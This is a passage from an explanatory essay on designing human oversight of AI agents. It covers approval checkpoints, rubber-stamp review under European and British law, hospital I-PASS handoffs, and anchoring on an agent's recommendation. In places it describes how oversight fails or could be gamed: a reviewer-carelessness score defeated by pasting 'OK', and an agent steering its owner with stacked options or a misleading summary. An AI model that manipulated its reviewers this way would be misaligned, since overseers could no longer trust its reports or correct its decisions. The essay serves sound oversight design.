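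The framework recommends first limiting an agent's tools and access, then defining when it needs a person's approval. Suitable checkpoints include high-stakes decisions, actions that are hard to reverse (such as deleting data or making a payment), and behaviour outside the agent's normal pattern. The framework also warns about automation bias and recommends checking over time whether human oversight still works. The falling catch rate among Claude Code's testers is consistent with this concern.

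For the letting company, this approach would put a checkpoint before any rejection that depends on judgement, and another before the agent does something new, such as contacting an applicant's employer. The 120 rejections for homes already taken would not need one. But following the framework doesn't make a weak checkpoint lawful elsewhere. A company with checkpoints in all the right places would still fail the British test if it had one person reviewing 200 decisions an hour.

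*The Future of Agentic AI* (2026), a DRCF paper by four British regulators that isn't official policy, recommends clear thresholds for when an agent must seek approval. The regulators also agree that existing British law applies to agents.

### Do these laws make weak review respectable?

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) is the best-known case against such rules. Green examined 41 policies and found that they rely on people to notice and correct an algorithm's errors, which research suggests people can't do. He also argued that requiring oversight makes matters worse, because an agency can defend a flawed algorithm by pointing to the person who checks it, and blame that person when it goes wrong. Green would require the agency to justify using the algorithm at all, produce evidence that the proposed oversight works, and open both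 to public review before adoption.

*Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) describes a related mistake, the "MABA-MABA trap", named after old lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Policymakers see that an algorithm is bad at something and add a person to compensate. But someone who judges applicants well over a long conversation may not judge them well from a score in 18 seconds.

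The ICO's findings on recruitment support part of Green's argument. Most employers believed, or found it convenient to believe, that a manager's click put them outside the rules, so the candidates they rejected probably never heard about the right to challenge an automated decision. The laws encourage companies to claim human involvement, because a company that does so owes less to the people it rejects than one that admits to automation.

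The main reply is that a rubber stamp doesn't count as human involvement under the same laws. If the employee's confirmation isn't meaningful, the rejections remain automated and every right still applies. A rejected applicant can ask for the logic behind the decision, demand that a person review it and complain to a regulator. OQ did roughly this, and her request for her own data led to a ruling that binds credit agencies across the EU. The CJEU also described Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if nobody invokes it. Without these laws, the letting company could take its employee out of the process and owe the applicants no explanation. The policies Green examined also concerned governments, which can open a proposed algorithm to public review more easily than a landlord can.

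That reply is right about what the law provides, but applicants can use the right only if they find out how little review took place. The applicant receives a letter with an employee's name on it and can't see that the review took 18 seconds. OQ complained to the regulator in October 2018 and the judgment came in December 2023, a wait that few people looking for a flat could manage. The right is therefore most useful to regulators and campaign groups, who can demand the logs and act for many applicants at once. The AI Act addresses part of the problem differently, by giving people a right to an explanation of significant decisions based on many high-risk systems, including decisions that a person made with the system's help. An applicant can then get an answer without first proving that the reviewer was inattentive.

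Green's demand for evidence could also strengthen the existing tests without a new law. A regulator could accept a claim of meaningful involvement only if the company had measured it. To measure this, the letting company could plant acceptable applications marked "Reject" in the employee's queue. If the employee confirmed most of these rejections, the company would have to treat its rejections as automated and give applicants the rights that apply to automated decisions.

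## Hospital handoffs and the information a reviewer needs

A reviewer with plenty of time and authority can still decide badly if the screen shows only a name, a score and the word "Reject". Hospitals have tested what a handoff message should contain far more thoroughly than AI companies have, because doctors hand over their patients at every change of shift. The best-tested format, I-PASS, predates AI agents and was designed for handoffs between people. But a doctor coming on duty has much the same problem as the owner of an agent's decision, since both have only a few minutes to understand work they didn't do themselves.

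### The five parts of I-PASS

Each letter stands for a part of the handoff. The middle column below follows *Tool*, a guide from the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), a US federal agency. The patient is fictional.

| Part | What it contains | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Illness severity | Stable, unstable or "watcher" (a patient who might get worse) | "She's a watcher." |
| Patient summary | What brought the patient in, what has happened since, and the treatment plan | "She's six, came in this morning with severe asthma, and has been breathing more easily since noon." |
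| Action list | What to do, when, and who does it | "Check her breathing at ten and again at two." |
| Situation awareness and contingency plans | What is going on and what might happen | "If she needs more oxygen, call intensive care straight away." |
| Synthesis by the receiver | The receiver summarises the case, asks questions and restates the main actions | "So I check her at ten and two, and call intensive care if she needs more oxygen. Any allergies?" |

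Severity comes first so the receiver knows how closely to listen. The contingency plan lets the doctor who knows the patient think through the likely problems before leaving, so that a colleague who has never met the child doesn't have to do it alone overnight. In Endsley's terms, the plan adds the projection that a bare list of facts leaves out.

### The test in nine hospitals

*Changes in Medical Errors after Implementation of a Handoff Program* (Starmer, Spector and colleagues, 2014) tested I-PASS on children's wards in nine American and Canadian hospitals. Each hospital counted errors for six months, spent six months introducing the format to its residents (doctors training in a specialty), and then counted them again for six months at the same time of year. Research nurses searched patients' records five days a week and collected reports from staff. The study covered 10,740 admissions.

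| Per 100 admissions | Before | After | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All medical errors | 24.5 | 18.8 | −23% |
| Harm from preventable errors | 4.7 | 3.3 | −30% |
| Harm from care that involved no error | 3.0 | 2.8 | Not significant |
| Diagnostic errors | 3.3 | 2.1 | −36% |
| Medication errors | 12.0 | 11.1 | Not significant |

That is about one fewer preventable injury for every 70 admissions. The spoken handoff took 2.5 minutes per patient, compared with 2.4 before, and residents spent no less time with patients.

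The study had no separate control group, so something else may have improved care. But the hospitals started I-PASS at different times, which makes a single outside cause less likely, and harm that no handoff could have prevented hardly changed. The nurses who collected the data knew whether I-PASS had started, but the two doctors who classified each incident did not. The doctors agreed only about 70% of the time before discussing their differences.

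The results also varied a lot between hospitals. Errors fell significantly at six of the nine. At one of those six, they fell from 54.0 to 29.8 per 100 admissions, and without that hospital, the overall improvement drops from 23% to about 17%.

Medication errors made up almost half of all errors at the start and barely changed. A better handoff probably helps a doctor understand a patient but does little to keep the doctor from mistyping a dose. Similarly, a better message from an agent could help an owner judge a plan, but it won't stop the agent from putting a wrong digit in an order.

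Along with the template, the hospitals gave residents a two-hour workshop and role-play practice, had senior doctors watch their handoffs and give feedback, and put up posters reminding everyone to use the format. The study can't separate the effects of these measures, so a company that copies only the five headings shouldn't expect the same improvement.

### Later studies

*Implementation of the I-PASS handoff program in diverse clinical environments* (2022) extended the test to 32 hospitals and several specialties. Adverse events fell by 47%, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Structured patient handoffs cut adverse effects by nearly 50%, researchers find*. But residents reported these events themselves, as ACP Hospitalist's *Resident handoff quality, adverse event rate improved after I-PASS implementation* (2022) explains, and they may report differently just after a safety campaign.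 The 30% fall in the earlier study is therefore better evidence.

Better handoff messages don't always measurably improve outcomes. In *Sustained Improvement in Quality of Patient Handoffs After Orthopaedic Surgery I-PASS Intervention*, Stenquist, Yeung and colleagues (2022) examined 705 electronic handoffs. Eight of nine targeted elements were still better after 18 months, but readmissions and urinary infections did not change significantly. That may be because many other things affect whether a surgical patient is readmitted.

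### Why the receiver repeats the case back

If the doctor coming on duty says "I check her at two" and leaves out the check at ten, the doctor going off duty can correct the mistake immediately. Having to summarise the case also makes people listen more carefully, because it's hard to restate a plan they haven't understood.

An approval button doesn't check whether the reviewer understood the request. Suppose an agent asks to cancel a contract. One manager knows that the cancellation is final, and another thinks the company can withdraw it next week. Both click "Approve", and the log records the same approval for each. In *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, a review of research on agents, Zhu and Cai (2026) warn against treating "an available takeover button as proof of effective control". A readback might have helped the Waymo worker who answered "No" about the school bus, if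 the next screen had asked them to confirm that the car should drive past.

Harvard Medical School's *Improved hospital handoffs cut adverse events almost half* reports that, in the 32-hospital study, doctors receiving a handoff gave a high-quality summary 31% of the time before I-PASS training and 83% of the time afterwards.

An agent can read the owner's answer back before acting on it, which is useful when the answer is ambiguous, such as "keep them, but chase the money". The agent can also check that the owner has understood the request by asking a question with a definite answer, such as "Can we withdraw this notice after sending it?" Software can check the reply instantly, whereas people asked for a written summary would probably paste the agent's own words. A company should save these questions for decisions that are hard to undo, or people will learn to click through them too.

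### What designers want agents to pass on

Software designers have proposed their own formats for agents' handoffs, but these have been tested much less. AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* warns that review becomes a formality when people see only the proposed action. It recommends also showing the agent's reasoning, its data sources and the possible consequences. AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* adds a history of the agent's actions so far. Because the full record can be very long, AWS recommends storing it where the reviewer can open it and highlighting the main factors.

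*Agentic Metacognition* (Xu, 2025) proposes a handoff for agents that get stuck. The person receives the original request, the conversation log, any partial results, the state of the task, and an explanation of what the agent was trying to do and why it stopped. In a test, a monitored agent succeeded in 84% of 517 runs, compared with 76% of 512 runs without monitoring. But only three runs led to a handoff, so handoffs can explain less than one percentage point of the difference. The average run also lasted about a tenth of a millisecond or less, far too short for a language model or a person to respond. The test therefore provides almost no evidence about whether the information in the handoff helps.

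The most detailed proposal is an unfinished internet standard, *The Human Escalation Mechanism (HEM) for Agentic AI Systems* (Sato, 2026). It specifies how separate software should pause an agent, send a request to a named person, and block any changes until that person answers. The current draft dates from September 2026 and expires in March 2027.

| Part of I-PASS | Closest match in AWS's guidance | Closest match in Sato's draft |
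| --- | --- | --- |
| Illness severity | Impact assessment | Type of trigger |
| Patient summary | The agent's reasoning and history | The agent's goal and the current state of the work |
| Action list | Proposed action | Requested action, or two to five options |
| Contingency plans | Possible consequences | Consequence of each option, and a time limit |
| Synthesis by the receiver | A logged reason for the decision | A written reason for some decisions |

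The draft's main advantage is the range of answers it allows. Besides approving, the owner can attach conditions, choose a different action, end the work, ask for more time or sometimes authorise a bigger budget. The account director at the linen supplier, for example, could replace the refund with a free month of service. The draft also requires the company to decide in advance what happens if nobody answers, but the request has no required field for telling the owner what the company decided.

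Neither format tests whether the reviewer has understood the request, and a written reason is a poor substitute for such a test. Under Sato's draft, an owner must give a reason to end an agent's work but usually not to approve, which could make approval the easiest answer for a tired owner.

Under the draft, the software gives each reviewer a score between 0 and 1, meant to detect careless approval, based on speed, variety of answers, written reasons, hours worked and signs of stress. Someone who approved ten identical requests early in the day, each in under three seconds and without the recommended written reason, would score 0.35. Because the default limit is 0.40, the software would stop accepting their approvals for 30 minutes. If they pasted "OK" as the reason each time, they would score 0.55 and could keep approving, because the draft forbids the software from judging the quality of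 a reason.

### When a confident agent asks for help

There is little evidence on how well people oversee agents with any of these formats. Microsoft's Magentic-UI lets a person edit an agent's plan, take over partway and approve risky actions. Microsoft tested it partly with simulated users. Such tests can measure whether help improves the agent's results, but not how often a tired person notices a mistake. Zhu and Cai list the Magentic-UI report among technical reports that offer only provisional evidence. The study of testers using Claude Code, who refused 13.6% of dangerous commands, is still better evidence of how often people catch dangerous actions.

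*Tiered Agentic Oversight* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) studies a medical system in which AI agents play nurses, doctors and specialists, arranged in three tiers. Each agent rates a case's risk, reports its confidence in that rating, explains its reasoning and says whether to pass the case to a higher tier. The system can also ask for a human clinician.

These requests for human help often came with high confidence because the score measures confidence in the risk rating. An agent that is 95% sure a patient with chest pain is in danger has good reason to call a doctor. Kim and colleagues found that when agents were more than 90% confident and asked for a person, the system considered most of the cases high or critical risk.

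A company whose agent hands over decisions only when the agent's confidence is low would miss these cases. The handoff message also has to include what the agent is confident about. A doctor could easily take "Confidence: 95%" to mean that the proposed treatment is right, when it means that the patient is probably in danger.

Kim and colleagues also tested clinician feedback on the system's medical triage (deciding how urgently patients need care), and accuracy rose from 40% to 60%. In 100 such cases, feedback would correct at least 20 of the 60 wrong answers, leaving 40 wrong answers. The system scored 62% without clinicians on the main triage benchmark, so the cases in the clinician study may have been harder. To decide whether such feedback is worthwhile, a hospital would also need to know how long it takes and how often clinicians replace a right answer with a wrong one.

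### Cancelling a late supplier's contract

Suppose an agent at the linen supplier notices that the company's detergent maker has delivered late three times in 90 days. The contract allows cancellation for this, and another maker charges less, so the agent prepares a cancellation notice. Any notice that ends a contract goes to the purchasing director. The simplest prompt would be "Cancel detergent contract after repeated late deliveries?" with two buttons.

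A useful operating picture fits on one screen:

| | What the director sees |
| --- | --- |
| Decision | How should we respond to the detergent maker's late deliveries? |
| Deadline | Friday at 5 p.m., when our right to cancel over these deliveries ends |
| Trigger | Legally consequential decision: cancelling would end a contract with $80,000 of orders left |
| Facts and sources | The last three deliveries entered our stock four, two and six days late (warehouse log). Three late deliveries in 90 days allow us to cancel (contract, clause 9). We have enough detergent for 12 days (Monday's stock count). Another maker can deliver in nine days and charges 5% less (written quote). |
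| Unknown | Why the deliveries were late, and how reliable the other maker is |
| If nobody answers | On Thursday at noon, this question goes to the operations director. If neither of you answers by the deadline, I'll send nothing and the contract will continue. |

The options appear underneath:

| Option | What we gain | Who could lose | Can we undo it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cancel the contract | $4,000 on the remaining orders | The detergent maker, and our hotels if the new maker is more than three days late | Only if the detergent maker agrees |
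| Claim late fees | $4,500 | The detergent maker | We can drop the claim, but it may still damage the relationship |
| Extend the deadline | 30 more days to decide | Nobody, but the maker may refuse | Yes, we can still cancel within the 30 days |

This layout lets the director see that late fees are worth more than the cheaper detergent, and that the company could claim them while asking for more time. The two-button prompt would have hidden both points.

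The last column also shows why marking an action as reversible or not, as Sato's draft does, isn't enough. The company can withdraw a claim for late fees, but the detergent maker may remember it.

AWS recommends a safe fallback when nobody answers, which usually means blocking the action. Here, that would prevent a mistaken cancellation but also give up the right to cancel over these deliveries. The agent should therefore send the question well before Friday, and the director should know what will happen if nobody answers.

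The fuller message takes the director perhaps two minutes longer to read than the simple prompt, and that time costs about $5. Suppose 5% of such cancellations are mistakes and each mistake costs $40,000. If the fuller message raises the director's catch rate by ten percentage points, it saves an average of $200 per cancellation.

### Should the agent's recommendation come first?

The operating picture above leaves out what the agent would do, because people's judgements tend to stay close to the first answer they see, an effect called anchoring. In a 1974 experiment, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune, then asked people what share of the United Nations' members were African countries. The median guess was 25% when the wheel stopped at 10 and 45% when it stopped at 65, even though the wheel obviously had nothing to do with the question.

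An agent's recommendation is more relevant to a decision than the result of a wheel spin, so people have better reasons to follow it. That makes it harder to tell whether they have thought about the recommendation. The analysts in Anthropic's trial usually adopted their agent's preference, even though a coin flip had determined it.

One remedy is to ask for the owner's answer before showing the AI's. In a 2021 experiment with 199 participants, Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested three ways to make people think before relying on an AI's advice, including having them make their own decision first. Across the three methods, people followed bad advice less often than when they were simply shown the advice and an explanation. But people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that worked best, so a company that chooses its screens by user satisfaction will probably choose less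 effective ones.

Asking for a person's decision before showing the agent's recommendation takes some care, because the request often reveals the recommendation. A director who reads "Approve cancellation?" already knows what the agent recommends. In the detergent example, the agent asks how to respond to the late deliveries and lists the options without stating a preference. After the director chooses, the software can show the agent's recommendation and reasons. If the recommendation differs from the director's choice, the director can reconsider or ask a colleague.

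Sato's draft addresses part of this problem. It bans loaded wording in descriptions of consequences, so a message can include "this will delete the record" but not "unfortunately, this will delete the record." It also requires options to appear in random or alphabetical order. Random order is better because alphabetical order would always put "Cancel the contract" first. But the draft lets the software mark one option as recommended in the same message, which could undo much of the benefit of neutral wording.

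The agent can also influence the choice through the options it lists. If it prefers to cancel, it might offer two obviously bad alternatives. The owner should always be able to add an option, and for large decisions it may be worth asking for their own options before showing the list.

For small or easily reversible decisions, showing the recommendation straight away is fine, because a second step would take more effort than it saves. It also makes sense in an emergency, since a doctor shouldn't have to write down an independent opinion before seeing an alert that a patient has stopped breathing.

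### Checking a summary written by the agent

An agent that has misunderstood a situation will usually repeat the misunderstanding in its summary. In the detergent example, the warehouse log records when staff scanned the goods into stock. The gate record shows that the second delivery arrived on time, but the truck waited two days because the company's own loading dock was closed.

So only two deliveries were late, and the company has no right to cancel. Sending the notice could break the contract, and the detergent maker could sue for its lost profit on the remaining $80,000 of orders. Every fact in the agent's message is accurate and has a source, so a director who checks the warehouse log will find the same dates the agent gave. The problem is in a record that the agent didn't consult.

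Zhu and Cai argue that verification should compare the goal with what has happened, instead of asking the same model whether it succeeded. For the detergent contract, ordinary software could compare the gate record with the warehouse log. A second model could also check the contract, both records and the draft notice for evidence against cancelling. Ideally it would be a different model from the agent's, and it shouldn't be given the agent's summary.

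Sato's draft has separate software assemble and sign each request, so that nobody can change it on the way to the owner. But the agent still supplies the description of its goal and confidence, and the signature doesn't prove that this description is true. The draft also forbids agents from manipulating reviewers, but acknowledges that software can't reliably detect every misleading message.

AWS's advice to show the agent's reasoning also conflicts with the design of Claude Code's classifier, which never sees that reasoning. A persuasive explanation can mislead people as well as software. A reasonable compromise is to show the owner the facts and original records first, and the agent's reasoning only after the owner has formed a view. The reasoning is still useful then because it may reveal an assumption, such as "the scan date is the delivery date".

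A company can't investigate every summary this thoroughly, but it can check a sample. In the nine-hospital study, research nurses examined 432 written handoff documents for nine required elements and listened to recordings of 207 spoken handoff sessions. A company could likewise compare sampled agent messages with the full records to find important facts the agents left out.
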